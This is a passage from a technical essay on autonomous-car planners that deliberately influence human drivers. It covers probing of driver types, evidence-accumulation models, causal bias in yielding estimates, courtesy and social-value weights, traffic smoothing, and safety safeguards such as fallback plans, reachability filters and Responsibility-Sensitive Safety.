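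Watching alone could not reveal the driver's preferred speed, because a driver stuck behind a car travelling at 20 metres per second drives at about that speed whatever she prefers. The autonomous car started with 30 equally likely values for her preferred speed and alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing. After 50 seconds, its best estimate was 23.56 metres per second, while the true value was 25. A car that only watched estimated 19.86.

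Wang and colleagues' 2023 probing rule differs slightly from Sadigh's. It rewards the car for changing its belief, and it measures the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two probability distributions. If the estimated probability that the person is attentive falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the entropy of the belief stays the same, so Sadigh's term gives no reward. The 2023 rule gives a large reward, because the earlier belief was probably wrong.

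Once the estimate passed a cutoff of 23 metres per second, the car waited until it was near the widest gap in the inner lane and then slowed down in front of the human, who changed lanes to get past. The car chose to influence this driver because of the probe; with the passive estimate, it would have left the driver alone. All the drivers were simulated using a standard formula for how one car follows another. The results show that the estimate can recover a number that the experimenters put into the formula, but not that a real person would interpret the blocking as an invitation to change lanes.

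Later designs probe for more than a driver's type. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) computes entropy over both what a person intends and how she might carry it out. The controller in Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu's *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) keeps larger safety margins while its estimate of the other driver is uncertain and relaxes them as the uncertainty falls, so a successful probe also lets the car drive less defensively.

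### How long a person takes to decide

The noisily rational model gives a probability for each action but leaves out the time a person needs to choose it. Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists developed for laboratory tasks, predict the choice and its timing together. A person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, which triggers "go" or "wait". In the most common version, the running total D changes over a short time dt by:

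dD = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and σ dW is random noise. If the person starts at zero, with "go" at +a and "wait" at −a, and the drift stays constant, then:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/σ²))

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is watching an approaching car. With a = 1, σ = 1 and a drift of 0.69 per second, the drift-diffusion model predicts that she crosses 80% of the time and takes 0.87 seconds on average to decide. The noisily rational model gives the same probability if she values crossing 1.39 more than waiting, but it doesn't predict how long she takes. If she is more careful and needs twice as much evidence (a = 2), she crosses 94% of the time and takes about 2.5 seconds on average. If the car's planner assumes that she decides immediately, it may misinterpret her hesitation as a decision not to cross.

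In real traffic, the evidence changes as the car approaches. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren et al., 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply these models to traffic. In nearly all of them, the drift varies with the situation. For pedestrians, it usually depends on how soon the vehicle will arrive. For a driver about to brake, it depends on looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in her field of view. Many braking models have a single threshold because they predict only when she will brake.

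These models also give a more believable account of distraction. Someone playing a phone game presumably minds crashing as much as anybody else but notices the danger later, whereas Sadigh's model treats a distracted driver as caring less about collisions. One of the reviewed studies found that a demanding mental task was best modelled as a weaker response to the evidence, and measurements of brain activity supported this. In another, the model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it gave looming less weight while the driver glanced away from the road. In a single-threshold model, halving the drift doubles the average time before braking.

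Support for the basic idea is fairly good, but narrower than one might expect from 28 publications. Seven compared accumulation with a simpler rule, under which a person reacts as soon as some cue passes a fixed level. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the simpler rule. But two of the five used the same data, and the other three share an author who also worked on the review. Twenty-three of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review, as Bontje and colleagues acknowledge.

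How well accumulation models predict behaviour compared with other models depends on the behaviour. In one study, an ordinary regression predicted brake timing better than an accumulation model, and in another, a neural network predicted pedestrian crossings about equally well. Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, adapted a model that combines accumulation with a guess about what the other road user wants. It matched or beat established data-driven predictors on several datasets of drivers deciding whether to take a gap. They also compared a version in which both vehicles reacted to each other with one in which the vehicle with priority kept its speed. On the hardest cases, the simpler version was significantly better in 22% of comparisons and the fully interactive one in 7%, so modelling more interaction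 does not necessarily improve predictions.

The larger problem for a planner facing one particular driver is that 14 of the 28 publications fitted a single set of parameters to everyone's pooled data. Those parameters may not describe any individual. Only ten of the 28 tested a model on observations, conditions or datasets that they had not used to fit it. Engineers could treat the drift and the threshold as the hidden driver type and update a belief about them as before, but most of this research has not measured how much those parameters differ between people.

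The effect of a particular signal can be hard to predict. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, had 30 people in a simulator decide whether to overtake a slow vehicle while another car came towards them. In some trials the oncoming car slowed for two seconds and then regained its speed, which the experimenters expected to encourage overtaking. They found no evidence that this changed people's decisions or how long they took to decide, although similar nudges had worked at junctions. If everyone responds to a probe in the same way, their responses can't help a vehicle tell one kind of driver from another. Engineers therefore need data on which movements people react to.

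### Why recorded traffic overstates yielding

Human drivers tend to merge when somebody is already making room. An estimate of how often people will yield to an autonomous car can therefore be far too high if it is based on how often the driver behind yielded after a merge in recorded traffic.

Suppose that in half of all encounters the driver behind is already opening a gap, and that human drivers merge 90% of the time when they see this and 10% of the time otherwise. Of every 100 encounters, 45 are merges into an opening gap and five are merges without one, so the gap was already opening in 90% of recorded merges. If the driver behind then yields in 95% of merges into an opening gap and 40% of the others, the driver yields in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of recorded merges.

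An autonomous car that merges regardless of who is driving the other car meets the two kinds of driver equally often, so drivers yield to it in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5% of merges. The planner's estimate implied about 105 refusals in 1,000 merges, but there will be 325. Recording more traffic will not correct the estimate, because the extra merges come from drivers who make the same choices.

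If the recordings show whether the gap was already opening, engineers can estimate the yielding rate separately for each case and use the rate that fits the present situation. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) applies this reasoning to traffic density, which affects both the time to collision between two vehicles and whether a driver changes lanes. It compares situations with the same density to isolate the effect of the time to collision. Engineers can adjust only for what the sensors captured, though, and a recording of positions and speeds may not show a glance between two drivers.

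The merge causes only part of the 67.5%. Suppose that, with no car merging, 90% of the drivers who were opening a gap would have finished opening it and 10% of the others would have slowed anyway. Half of all drivers would then have made room regardless, and the merge accounts for the remaining 17.5 percentage points. A planner needs the 67.5% to judge whether a merge is safe, but the car's effect on people's behaviour is only the 17.5 points. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) makes a similar comparison by predicting what a driver would do if the autonomous car were absent and attributing any departure from that prediction to the car. This is a simplification, as the paper acknowledges, because the driver may be braking for a vehicle further ahead.

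A related error can arise even when the sensors have recorded everything relevant up to the present. When engineers train a predictor that takes the car's planned path as an input, they supply the path that a recorded vehicle actually followed. That path contains clues about the other driver, because the person driving that vehicle was reacting to her. If the vehicle accelerated smoothly through a junction, the other driver had probably let it through.

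Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. In the notation of causal inference, p(h | r) is the probability that the human follows path h in encounters where the other vehicle happened to follow path r. A planner needs p(h | do(r)), the probability that the human follows h if the car follows r whatever the human does. In the merging example, the first probability is 89.5% and the second is 67.5%.

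In Tang and colleagues' simplest demonstration, two simulated cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human driver is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so she would arrive first and has priority. The robot car then accelerates hard to 10 metres per second. According to the conditional prediction, p(h | r), she always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues ran the manoeuvre in simulation, she sometimes kept going and the cars could collide. When she did yield, she began to slow much later than predicted. The conditional prediction in effect describes a driver who has been told the robot car's plan in advance, as does the leader-follower model.

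The usual way of testing predictors hides the problem, because it compares forecasts with what happened next in recordings where the other vehicle really was reacting to her. A model that uses the clues in that vehicle's path will therefore score better than one that correctly ignores them. Tang and colleagues propose a separate check based on timing. A driver cannot respond now to something the car will do in three seconds, so the later part of the car's path should not improve the forecast of her first movements. Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, failed this check on a large set of real driving data.

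Simulating the encounter one step at a time avoids this fault, because each driver reacts only to what has already happened. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) does this with a driver model learned from recordings. In one scene, the paper replaces one vehicle's actions with five seconds of steady braking and uses the model to control all the others. The vehicles that have no reason to respond carry on much as before. But the driver model is learned from ordinary traffic, so it can pass the timing check and still make the mistake in the merging example.

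Planners that pair their own candidate plans with a learned predictor, as *INTERACT* does, are vulnerable to both errors unless their engineers have tested for them. High scores in simulation are only partly reassuring, because a simulator can reveal that the predictor overestimates how likely people are to yield only if the simulated drivers refuse to yield about as often as real drivers do.

The most direct remedy is to record how people respond when the car's action did not depend on whether they were already giving way. Probing can provide such data if the planner did not use unrecorded cues to decide when to probe. A company could go further and randomize when its cars merge, choosing only among moments that its safety checks had already approved. This would be an experiment on other road users, so it might require their consent.

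## Choosing whose interests the car counts

The weights in a planner's reward function determine whether the car serves its passenger, the driver it influences or the traffic as a whole. For example, merging ahead of another driver might save the passenger three seconds, compared with merging behind her, but delay her by four. A planner that scores only the passenger's time will merge ahead, while one that adds up everybody's time will merge behind, because merging ahead loses a second overall. Both planners can predict these times correctly, using the same response model and search.

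In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to restrain planners that cut in because they predict that other drivers will brake.

### The courtesy cost

Their remedy is a courtesy cost, a penalty on the car for making another road user worse off than in a stated alternative. They write the objective as a cost, which the planner minimises:

total cost = the car's own cost + λ × courtesy cost

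courtesy cost = max(0, her cost under the car's plan − her cost in the alternative)

In the simulations, the human driver's cost combines safety, speed, comfort and distance from her goal, but this example counts only seconds. Merging ahead lowers the car's own cost by 3 and adds a courtesy cost of 4, which is multiplied by the courtesy weight λ. The total changes by −3 + 4λ, so the car merges if λ is below 0.75.

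Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives. In the first, the car is not on the road. In the second, it is there only to help the human driver and may hold up other traffic to do so. In the third, it keeps doing what it was doing. For the merge, all three give the same result, because the driver would have kept her speed in each.

The choice of alternative matters when the car is already in somebody's way. Suppose she is waiting to turn right onto a road and the car is approaching from her left. If it keeps its speed, she waits four seconds, and if it slows to let her out, its passenger loses three. Compared with an empty road or a helpful car, keeping its speed delays her by four seconds, so the car gives way once λ exceeds 0.75. Compared with the car carrying on, keeping its speed adds no delay, because that alternative already includes her wait, so the car goes first however large λ is.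 In Sun and colleagues' simulated version of this turn, the car also gave way under the first two alternatives and went first under the third.

The alternative makes a difference only because of the "max(0, …)" in the formula, which gives no credit for making her better off than in the alternative. Without it, the planner would subtract the same number from the cost of every plan, which cannot change their order. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, so a car should give more weight to avoiding inconvenience than to doing favours.

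The planner recomputes the third alternative at every step from the car's latest action. Once the car has begun to push towards a gap, the alternative therefore includes both the pushing and the other driver's braking, so the planner assigns little or no penalty to continuing to push. Fixing the alternative at the start of the encounter would avoid this problem.

In simulated lane changes, as λ increased, the car left a larger gap when merging ahead of the human driver, until she no longer had to brake. When she started at a higher speed, a courteous car merged behind her instead.

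The formula protects only the people whose interests it includes. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, a human driver was approaching in the opposite lane, and a third vehicle was following the car. The car was courteous only to the oncoming driver, and with a high enough weight it backed up to block the vehicle behind until the oncoming driver had passed. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on real roads. In an ordinary merge, the formula can also leave out the drivers behind the one it includes. If three of them lose two seconds each, merging delays other people by ten seconds in total, and counting all of them lowers the threshold for λ from 0.75 to 0.3.

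### Courtesy in human driving

Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy cost, using 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the lane changes by inverse reinforcement learning, one with the courtesy term and one without. On the other 53, the function with the courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the ones people had driven and left more room for the driver behind.

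The test on unseen lane changes is reassuring, since an extra term will nearly always improve the fit to the data used for learning. But adding the courtesy term also changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell about a hundredfold, and the weight on smooth acceleration rose by a similar factor. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gentler merging comes from concern for the other driver. Drivers who leave room behind them may also just want to avoid being hit.

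Engineers could not choose the weight λ from an estimate of human courtesy alone, even a perfect one. Sun and colleagues warn that a car perhaps should not optimise for a model of how people drive, and they call the weight difficult to set. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board. No passenger in an empty robotaxi benefits from saving three seconds, although the operator still benefits from a shorter trip.

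### An angle between selfish and altruistic

Psychologists measure how people divide rewards between themselves and somebody else, and call the result social value orientation. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, put it into a planner as an angle φ:

score = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × the other's reward

At 0° a driver is egoistic and counts only her own reward. At 45° she is prosocial and counts both equally, and at 90° she is altruistic and counts only the other person's. At −45° she is competitive and gains from the other person's loss.

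Merging scores 3 cos φ − 4 sin φ, and waiting scores zero. The merging score is positive when tan φ is below 0.75, so the car merges if its angle φ is below about 37° and waits if the angle is larger, as it is for a prosocial car.

In this case tan φ plays the same role as λ, but the two methods differ at the right turn. The angle method does not compare the car's action with an alternative, so a car set above 37° slows to let her out whatever it was doing before. Unlike the courtesy weight, the angle can also be negative. A car at −45° would cut in even if doing so saved its passenger no time. Such a setting works like an effect term that rewards the car for delaying people.

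Schwarting and colleagues used the angle mainly to predict other drivers. Their program computes the path a driver would take at each possible angle and keeps the angle whose path best matches the one she takes. On 92 recorded merges from US Highway 101, they compared their forecasts with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers cut the error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best fixed angle cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge cut it by 25%.

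The improvement from re-estimating the angle suggests that it reflects a driver's current behavior more than her personality. In one recorded merge, the driver in the target lane began as egoistic, became more prosocial as she dropped back to open a gap, and became egoistic again once the other car was in. Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than the rest, but this may partly reflect their situation, since a driver whose lane is about to end has good reason to push in.

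The car's own angle is a free choice. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set it, or that it could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge. They also say that a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative car. Passengers might accept a prosocial angle. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed traffic situations to a representative sample of people in Germany, who were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. But these were survey answers, and the same people might choose differently when late for work.

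### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars on the road

An engineer can also score a car's actions by their effect on the whole group. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that human drivers vary too much in altruism to be relied on, so autonomous cars should guide traffic towards socially better outcomes. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), the cars learn to form alliances and influence human drivers to raise the group's total utility. The total can improve even when some drivers are worse off. For example, a manoeuvre that saves four drivers two seconds each but delays a fifth by six saves the group two seconds overall.

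*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* applies Sadigh's planner to a collective goal, increasing road capacity. Autonomous cars can follow one another closely in a platoon, but only if no human driver is between them. The cars first sort themselves into lanes. In any lane meant only for autonomous cars, each one then checks for a human driver behind it and, if there is one, slows down until that driver loses patience and moves to the right. Finally, the cars form platoons in any remaining mixed lane.

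The paper's realistic example has cars 4 metres long, with gaps of 11 metres between autonomous cars and 30 metres everywhere else. If half the cars are autonomous and the order is random, each car takes up an average of 29.25 metres, including its gap. If all the autonomous cars are adjacent, this falls to 24.5 metres. A kilometre of lane then holds about 41 cars instead of 34, a gain of 19%. Grouping the autonomous cars could gain at most about 20% at these distances, whatever the mix of cars, and the theoretical limit for any distances is a doubling.

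Some rearrangements are not worth the disturbance they cause. According to the paper's formula, reordering the cars within the mixed lane of a two-lane road can add at most another 9% once the lanes are sorted as well as possible.

The paper also estimates that 20% more capacity would halve congestion delay, meaning only the extra time that congestion adds to a trip. In the traffic formula it uses, a trip that takes 10 minutes on an empty road takes 11.5 minutes when the road is at its practical capacity. With 20% more capacity, the same trip would take 10.7 minutes. The time saved would be much greater on a badly overloaded road.

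These savings go to all road users, including human drivers, but the drivers whom the cars push out of a lane lose time first. Whether they get that time back depends on how far they travel on the improved road. The simulation used 20 vehicles and no real people, and it measured capacity but not the displaced drivers' journey times. It also kept the original planner's limit of one human driver per autonomous car.

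### Steering people by price

If all drivers take the quickest road, it fills up until it is no quicker than the next one. Average travel time would fall if some of them took a longer road, but few have a reason to do so. *The Green Choice* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2019) proposes what amounts to paying people to take the longer road. A ride service with autonomous cars sets a price for each route, and its riders weigh time against money. Everyone else drives their own car and takes the fastest road. The software predicts how both groups will respond and searches for the prices that best combine short journeys with a large number of vehicles served.

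Bıyık and colleagues asked 21 people 40 questions each, and each question offered a choice between four priced routes and walking. They used the answers to estimate how each person valued time and money, computed prices for five imaginary road networks, and had the same people choose again. These choices would have made average travel time 4% to 50% lower than in the best outcome without prices for the same number of vehicles, with a reduction of roughly half in two of the five networks.

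People who drive themselves benefit from this because they pay nothing and the faster roads are less crowded. The service's riders all see the same prices, but those who can least afford the fast route will tend to end up on the slow one. Others walk instead of paying, and in one network so many did so that traffic was 37% below the forecast.

The average covers only people in vehicles, so it leaves out the time pedestrians lose. In a separate simulation, Bıyık and colleagues varied the weight the software placed on serving more vehicles. The average trip was shortest, at 90 seconds, when this weight was low, but the service then carried only about 3% of the people who wanted a ride. Carrying nearly all of them raised the average to 111 seconds, still below the 126 seconds of the best outcome without prices.

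### Damping stop-and-go waves

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes a little can make the next driver brake harder, and the slowdown grows as it passes back along the lane. An automated car can absorb the slowdown by holding a steady speed. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 10 metres per second and 20 seconds at 2. An automated car travelling at a steady 6 metres per second covers the same 240 metres in 40 seconds. The gap in front of it grows by 80 metres and then closes again, and the driver behind never has to slow to 2 metres per second. That driver is held back for a while but loses no time over the full cycle. However, drivers in other lanes may move into the gap while it is open.

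Researchers first tested this with 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round. Stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle, and one automated car was enough to remove them. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that fuel use fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98% in one such run. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports smaller reductions of 28% and 74% with another controller. In some runs the average speed also rose, so the drivers held back by the automated car travelled faster than they would have in the wave. But the track had only one lane, so these runs did not test what happens when drivers can change lanes.

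In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars into traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes how several teams ran different controllers side by side. Jang and colleagues developed some of these controllers by trial and error in simulation (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, 2024).

In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analysed one of these cars during a morning rush hour. Its controller computed three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car able to stop even if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible, the second brought it towards the estimated average speed of the traffic, and the third responded to the vehicle ahead as gently as safety allowed. Roadside cameras tracked every vehicle around the car. Over the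 1.4 kilometres behind it, the variance of speed was 50% lower than in front of it, so the typical deviation from the average speed was about 29% smaller. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and the waves began to reappear at around 600 metres.

This is better evidence than the ring, because the drivers were ordinary commuters on a four-lane road. But it comes from one car on one morning, and traffic ahead of a car can differ from traffic behind it for other reasons. Smoother traffic is also not necessarily faster, so the people behind may have had an easier drive without arriving any sooner. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page, the project's own account, automated cars can smooth the waves when they make up about 5% of traffic. Hayat and colleagues expected only 1 to 3% in the trial, and because the waves returned after 600 metres, the spacing between the automated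 cars matters a good deal.

Automation alone does not guarantee smoother traffic. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists experiments on lines of cars with commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In these experiments, changes in speed grew as they passed from each car to the one behind. One of the studies attributes this to the manufacturers' algorithms rather than to adaptive cruise control itself. A manufacturer that tunes the system only for its own customers can therefore make traffic worse for everyone behind them without intending to influence those drivers.

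### Who pays over many journeys

A driver held back by a wave-damping car also benefits from the manoeuvre. A driver delayed by a merging car gets nothing from the merge, but she may be the passenger next time. A prosocial car would make a merge that saves its passenger four seconds and delays another driver by three. Someone who is the passenger in half of these encounters and the other driver in the rest gains half a second per encounter on average, but someone who never rides in such a car loses three seconds every time.

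Courteous cars may also recover some of what they give up. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* found that courteous vehicles could benefit themselves, particularly in heavy traffic. But no strategy was best on every measure. In moderate and heavy traffic, a strategy labelled egoism moved traffic better and more fairly than one labelled altruism at the same level of courtesy, but was less safe. An engineer who wants to serve "traffic as a whole" therefore still has to decide how much safety, if any, to give up for faster or fairer traffic, and whether it is permissible to make that trade on other people's behalf.

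## Keeping the manoeuvre safe when the person does not respond as predicted

A manoeuvre that relies on another person's response can fail in several ways, some of which look like successes in the car's data.

### How influence goes wrong

The simplest failure is that the person does not react. On the slip road, the driver behind is looking at a phone, so the gap stays at 30 metres. Even an attentive driver takes about a second to react, and during that time the planner cannot distinguish a slow response from no response.

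A person can also notice the movement and misread it. The driver at the four-way stop may think the reversing car is parking or making room for a lorry, and wait to see what it does next. If the planner abandons the manoeuvre and the car moves forward just as she decides to go, the two vehicles meet in the junction. A response that comes late or in the wrong direction is the sign of a misreading, and both vehicles may then stop and start together.

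Some people respond too strongly. The driver behind a merging car may brake hard when the planner predicted she would only ease off the accelerator. The gap opens faster than predicted, so the merge looks better than planned, but the driver behind her has to brake hard too. Only a planner that tracks that second driver will detect the problem.

The hardest failure to detect is one in which the person does what the planner predicted. For example, an autonomous car in the nearer of two lanes stops to let a pedestrian cross. She walks past it into the next lane and is hit by another car, because the stopped car hid her and the other driver from each other. The response model predicted her behaviour correctly, so a log that covers only her and the autonomous car will record a success.

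The manoeuvre can also endanger someone behind the car. A car that reverses at the four-way stop to let the driver in front cross can back towards a cyclist who is rolling up to the line, even if the driver reads the signal correctly. Sadigh's original planner allowed for only one human, so a cyclist would not have affected how it scored a manoeuvre. Before signalling, a planner therefore has to check both the car's own path and the path it is inviting somebody to take.

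### How likely a response has to be

The planner also needs a rule for deciding when a response is likely enough to rely on. Let a successful merge be worth 1 point, a failed one cost 5, and waiting score zero. If the driver yields with probability p, merging beats waiting on average when:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 > 0, so p > 5/6

The car should go only if the chance of yielding exceeds 83.3%. The estimate from recorded merges is 89.5%, so the car attempts every merge, and the planner expects to gain 0.37 points each time. But the true rate is 67.5%, so the response model is wrong by 22 percentage points. The car should never attempt the manoeuvre, and it loses an average of 0.95 points per merge.

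This calculation leaves out the other driver. If she also loses 5 points when a merge fails, the total loss is 10 and the threshold rises to 10/11, or 90.9%, which is above even the inflated estimate. She may also lose something when a merge succeeds, because she has to brake. If she loses half a point by braking, a success gains only 0.5 in total and the threshold rises to 95.2%. At the four-way stop, however, she benefits from going first. If she gains 1 point, a success is worth 2 in total and the threshold returns to 5/6.

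Using an average cost is reasonable when failures are frequent and mild, but much less so when a few are catastrophic. The cost of 5 might be an average over 1,000 failures, with 999 counting 1 point each because the car merely drops back, and one counting 4,000 because somebody is badly hurt. If the serious crash actually happens once in 250 failures, the average cost is 17 and the threshold is 94.4%. Yet a test with 250 failures would have a 37% chance of containing no serious crash.

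In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove that for any accident with a small probability of 1 in N per trial, there is at least a 14% chance that N trials will miss it. They estimate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

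One response is to make the planner risk-averse. Engineers commonly do this by averaging e raised to the power of each outcome's penalty, which gives bad outcomes far more weight than their probability alone would. With the original values of 1 and 5, this raises the threshold from 83.3% to 99.6%. Mingyu Wang's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Safe interactive motion planning for autonomous cars*, reports that risk-aware planners behaved more safely than others in simulated safety-critical situations with uncertain outcomes. A risk-averse planner still depends on the estimated probabilities, and the safeguards below are meant to reduce that dependence.

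### Keeping a way out

The most direct safeguard is a fallback plan that needs no cooperation from the person. Before each step, the planner computes the intended manoeuvre and a fallback that begins where that step would end. The car takes the step only if the planner finds both. If the planner cannot find a new fallback, the car carries out the one found a step earlier, which is still available, so it always has a fallback.

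A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. Until it is 50 metres from the end of the slip road, it can move up to the lane line, signal and wait for the driver behind to respond. After that, it must brake unless there is a gap it can safely enter regardless of what the driver does. If the driver never looks up, the car fails to merge but does not crash.

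This guarantee holds only if the sensors and brakes work and other people stay within the range of behaviour that the fallback allows for. For example, somebody following too closely on the slip road could make the emergency stop dangerous. The method still lets the car encourage a response, but the car cannot pass the last point of escape before the response has come.

A fallback manoeuvre that keeps the car safe may not protect the person it has influenced. For example, a car that stops to let a pedestrian cross is safe itself, but it cannot get her out of danger once she has walked into the second lane. Inviting someone to act therefore needs a stricter test than merging does, because the planner has to confirm that the person will be safe if she accepts.

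A branching plan covers several possible reactions. It starts with a shared opening, such as moving towards the lane line for 1.5 seconds, and then splits into one branch for a driver who slows and another for a driver who does not. The opening must keep both branches feasible, so the car moves across more cautiously than it would if the driver were certain to yield.

Branching too early can cause a collision. *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022) gives an example in which a robot has to prepare for a person going either straight ahead or left. Guarding against both for the whole plan is safe but restrictive. When the designer chose the branching time by rule of thumb, the robot had not seen enough of the person's movement to know which branch to take, and it collided. Bajcsy instead computes the longest time the robot could need to learn which way the person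 is going, and branches then. In a related example with a pedestrian, the minimum time needed to detect that she was not heading for the expected goal ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where she started.

A branching plan covers only the reactions it lists, and only if the car can tell them apart in time. If it lists only the other driver slowing or keeping her speed, both branches may be unsafe when she accelerates to close the gap.

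### Planning for everything a person could do

Reachability analysis considers every movement that is physically possible, rather than a list of likely reactions. If a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3, after two seconds she could be anywhere from 24 to 46 metres further on. This range is her forward reachable set, and a car that stays out of it cannot hit her at that moment. But the set grows so quickly that, as Bajcsy notes, it often leaves no safe route to the robot's goal.

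A less restrictive version accounts for the car's ability to react. It works backwards from a collision to find every combination of positions and speeds from which the other driver could force one within a fixed time, however well the car responds. Bajcsy calls this set a backward reachable tube. The calculation treats the encounter as a game in which the other driver tries to hit the car and the car tries to escape.

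For example, an autonomous car may have just merged ahead of a human driver travelling at the same speed. If she can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and the car at 1, she can close a 4-metre gap in two seconds, so any smaller gap belongs to the unsafe set. If she will not accelerate at more than 1, she cannot close the gap at all. The size of the unsafe set therefore depends on what the engineer assumes she might do.

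The car uses the result as a safety filter. The ordinary planner can choose any action until the car reaches the edge of the unsafe set, but then a separate controller takes over and steers or brakes away from it. This guarantees that the car can avoid a collision within the chosen time, provided that the limits on both vehicles' movements are correct, the sensors are accurate and the car starts outside the set. The guarantee holds even if the planner is complicated or unreliable. However, because the method plans for a driver who is trying to cause a crash, the car abandons many merges that the actual driver would have allowed.

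### Noticing that the response model is wrong

A planner can make its assumptions about a person narrower or wider depending on how well the response model has been predicting her. Bajcsy does this with the noisily rational model by multiplying all its rewards by a number β:

P(action) is proportional to e^(β × reward)

When β is large, the model predicts that the person will nearly always take the highest-reward action, and when β is zero, all actions are equally likely. Researchers often call β the person's rationality, but Bajcsy treats it as the robot's confidence in its model, because a person who does not act as predicted may have a good reason that the robot cannot detect.

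In the earlier example, the model predicts that the attentive driver will brake with probability 0.8. The planner starts by giving equal weight to β = 1, which keeps this prediction, and β = 0, which makes braking and holding speed equally likely, so it predicts braking with probability 0.65. She holds her speed, which had a probability of 0.2 under β = 1 and 0.5 under β = 0, so the probability the planner gives β = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If she holds her speed again, it falls to 0.14 and the predicted probability of braking drops to 0.54. The method also allows a small chance at each step that β has changed, so the planner can lose or regain confidence in the model during the encounter.

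The planner can use a low β to detect a driver whose behaviour its model does not explain. For example, it can detect an aggressive driver, whom a planner limited to attentive and distracted types would misclassify.

In Bajcsy's demonstration, a small drone flew through a room while a pedestrian walked towards a known goal. She stepped around a spill that the drone could not detect. With β fixed at a high value, the drone kept predicting with high confidence that she would walk straight ahead, and it collided with her. When it updated β from her movements, its predictions spread out as soon as she turned, and it kept clear of her.

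For cars, Bajcsy combined this monitor with the safety filter. The car estimates whether the other driver is acting as a leader or a follower, and how far to trust that model. It discards movements she is very unlikely to make and computes the unsafe set from the rest. The set shrinks when the model fits and grows back towards the full worst case when it does not.

Bajcsy tested this on simulated drivers, with 20 interactions in each condition. The override rate measures how often the safety controller took over. At a roundabout, when drivers behaved as the model assumed, the rate fell from 23.3 with the full unsafe set to 4.7. With distracted drivers who held their controls constant, it was about 42 under both methods. Neither method led to any collisions. When Bajcsy removed the confidence estimate but kept the leader-follower model, the car crashed into distracted drivers in 25% of runs.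 The comparison is good evidence that the confidence estimate matters, but zero collisions in 20 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 14%.

The monitor thus lets the car influence a person more when she seems to be responding and less when she does not. But using it means losing the worst-case guarantee. A driver who has behaved as predicted for several seconds may then look at her phone, and the planner will detect this only after she has failed to react. The monitor also does not protect the pedestrian in the second lane, because she is behaving exactly as predicted and the planner's confidence in its prediction rises as she walks into danger.

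### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can also decide in advance which behaviour the car may count on from other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. There are five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given and not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

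The first rule sets a minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and w the front car's. The rear driver takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The formula takes the longest distance the rear car could need to stop, subtracts the shortest distance in which the front car could stop, and treats a negative result as zero.

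Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear driver responds in one second without accelerating. The distance she needs is then 20 metres, the same margin the cautious planner required at each end of its gap. If the planner can assume only that she will brake at 5 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 35 metres. Once she has eased off to 17 metres per second, it falls to about 21 metres, and her slowing also widens the gap.

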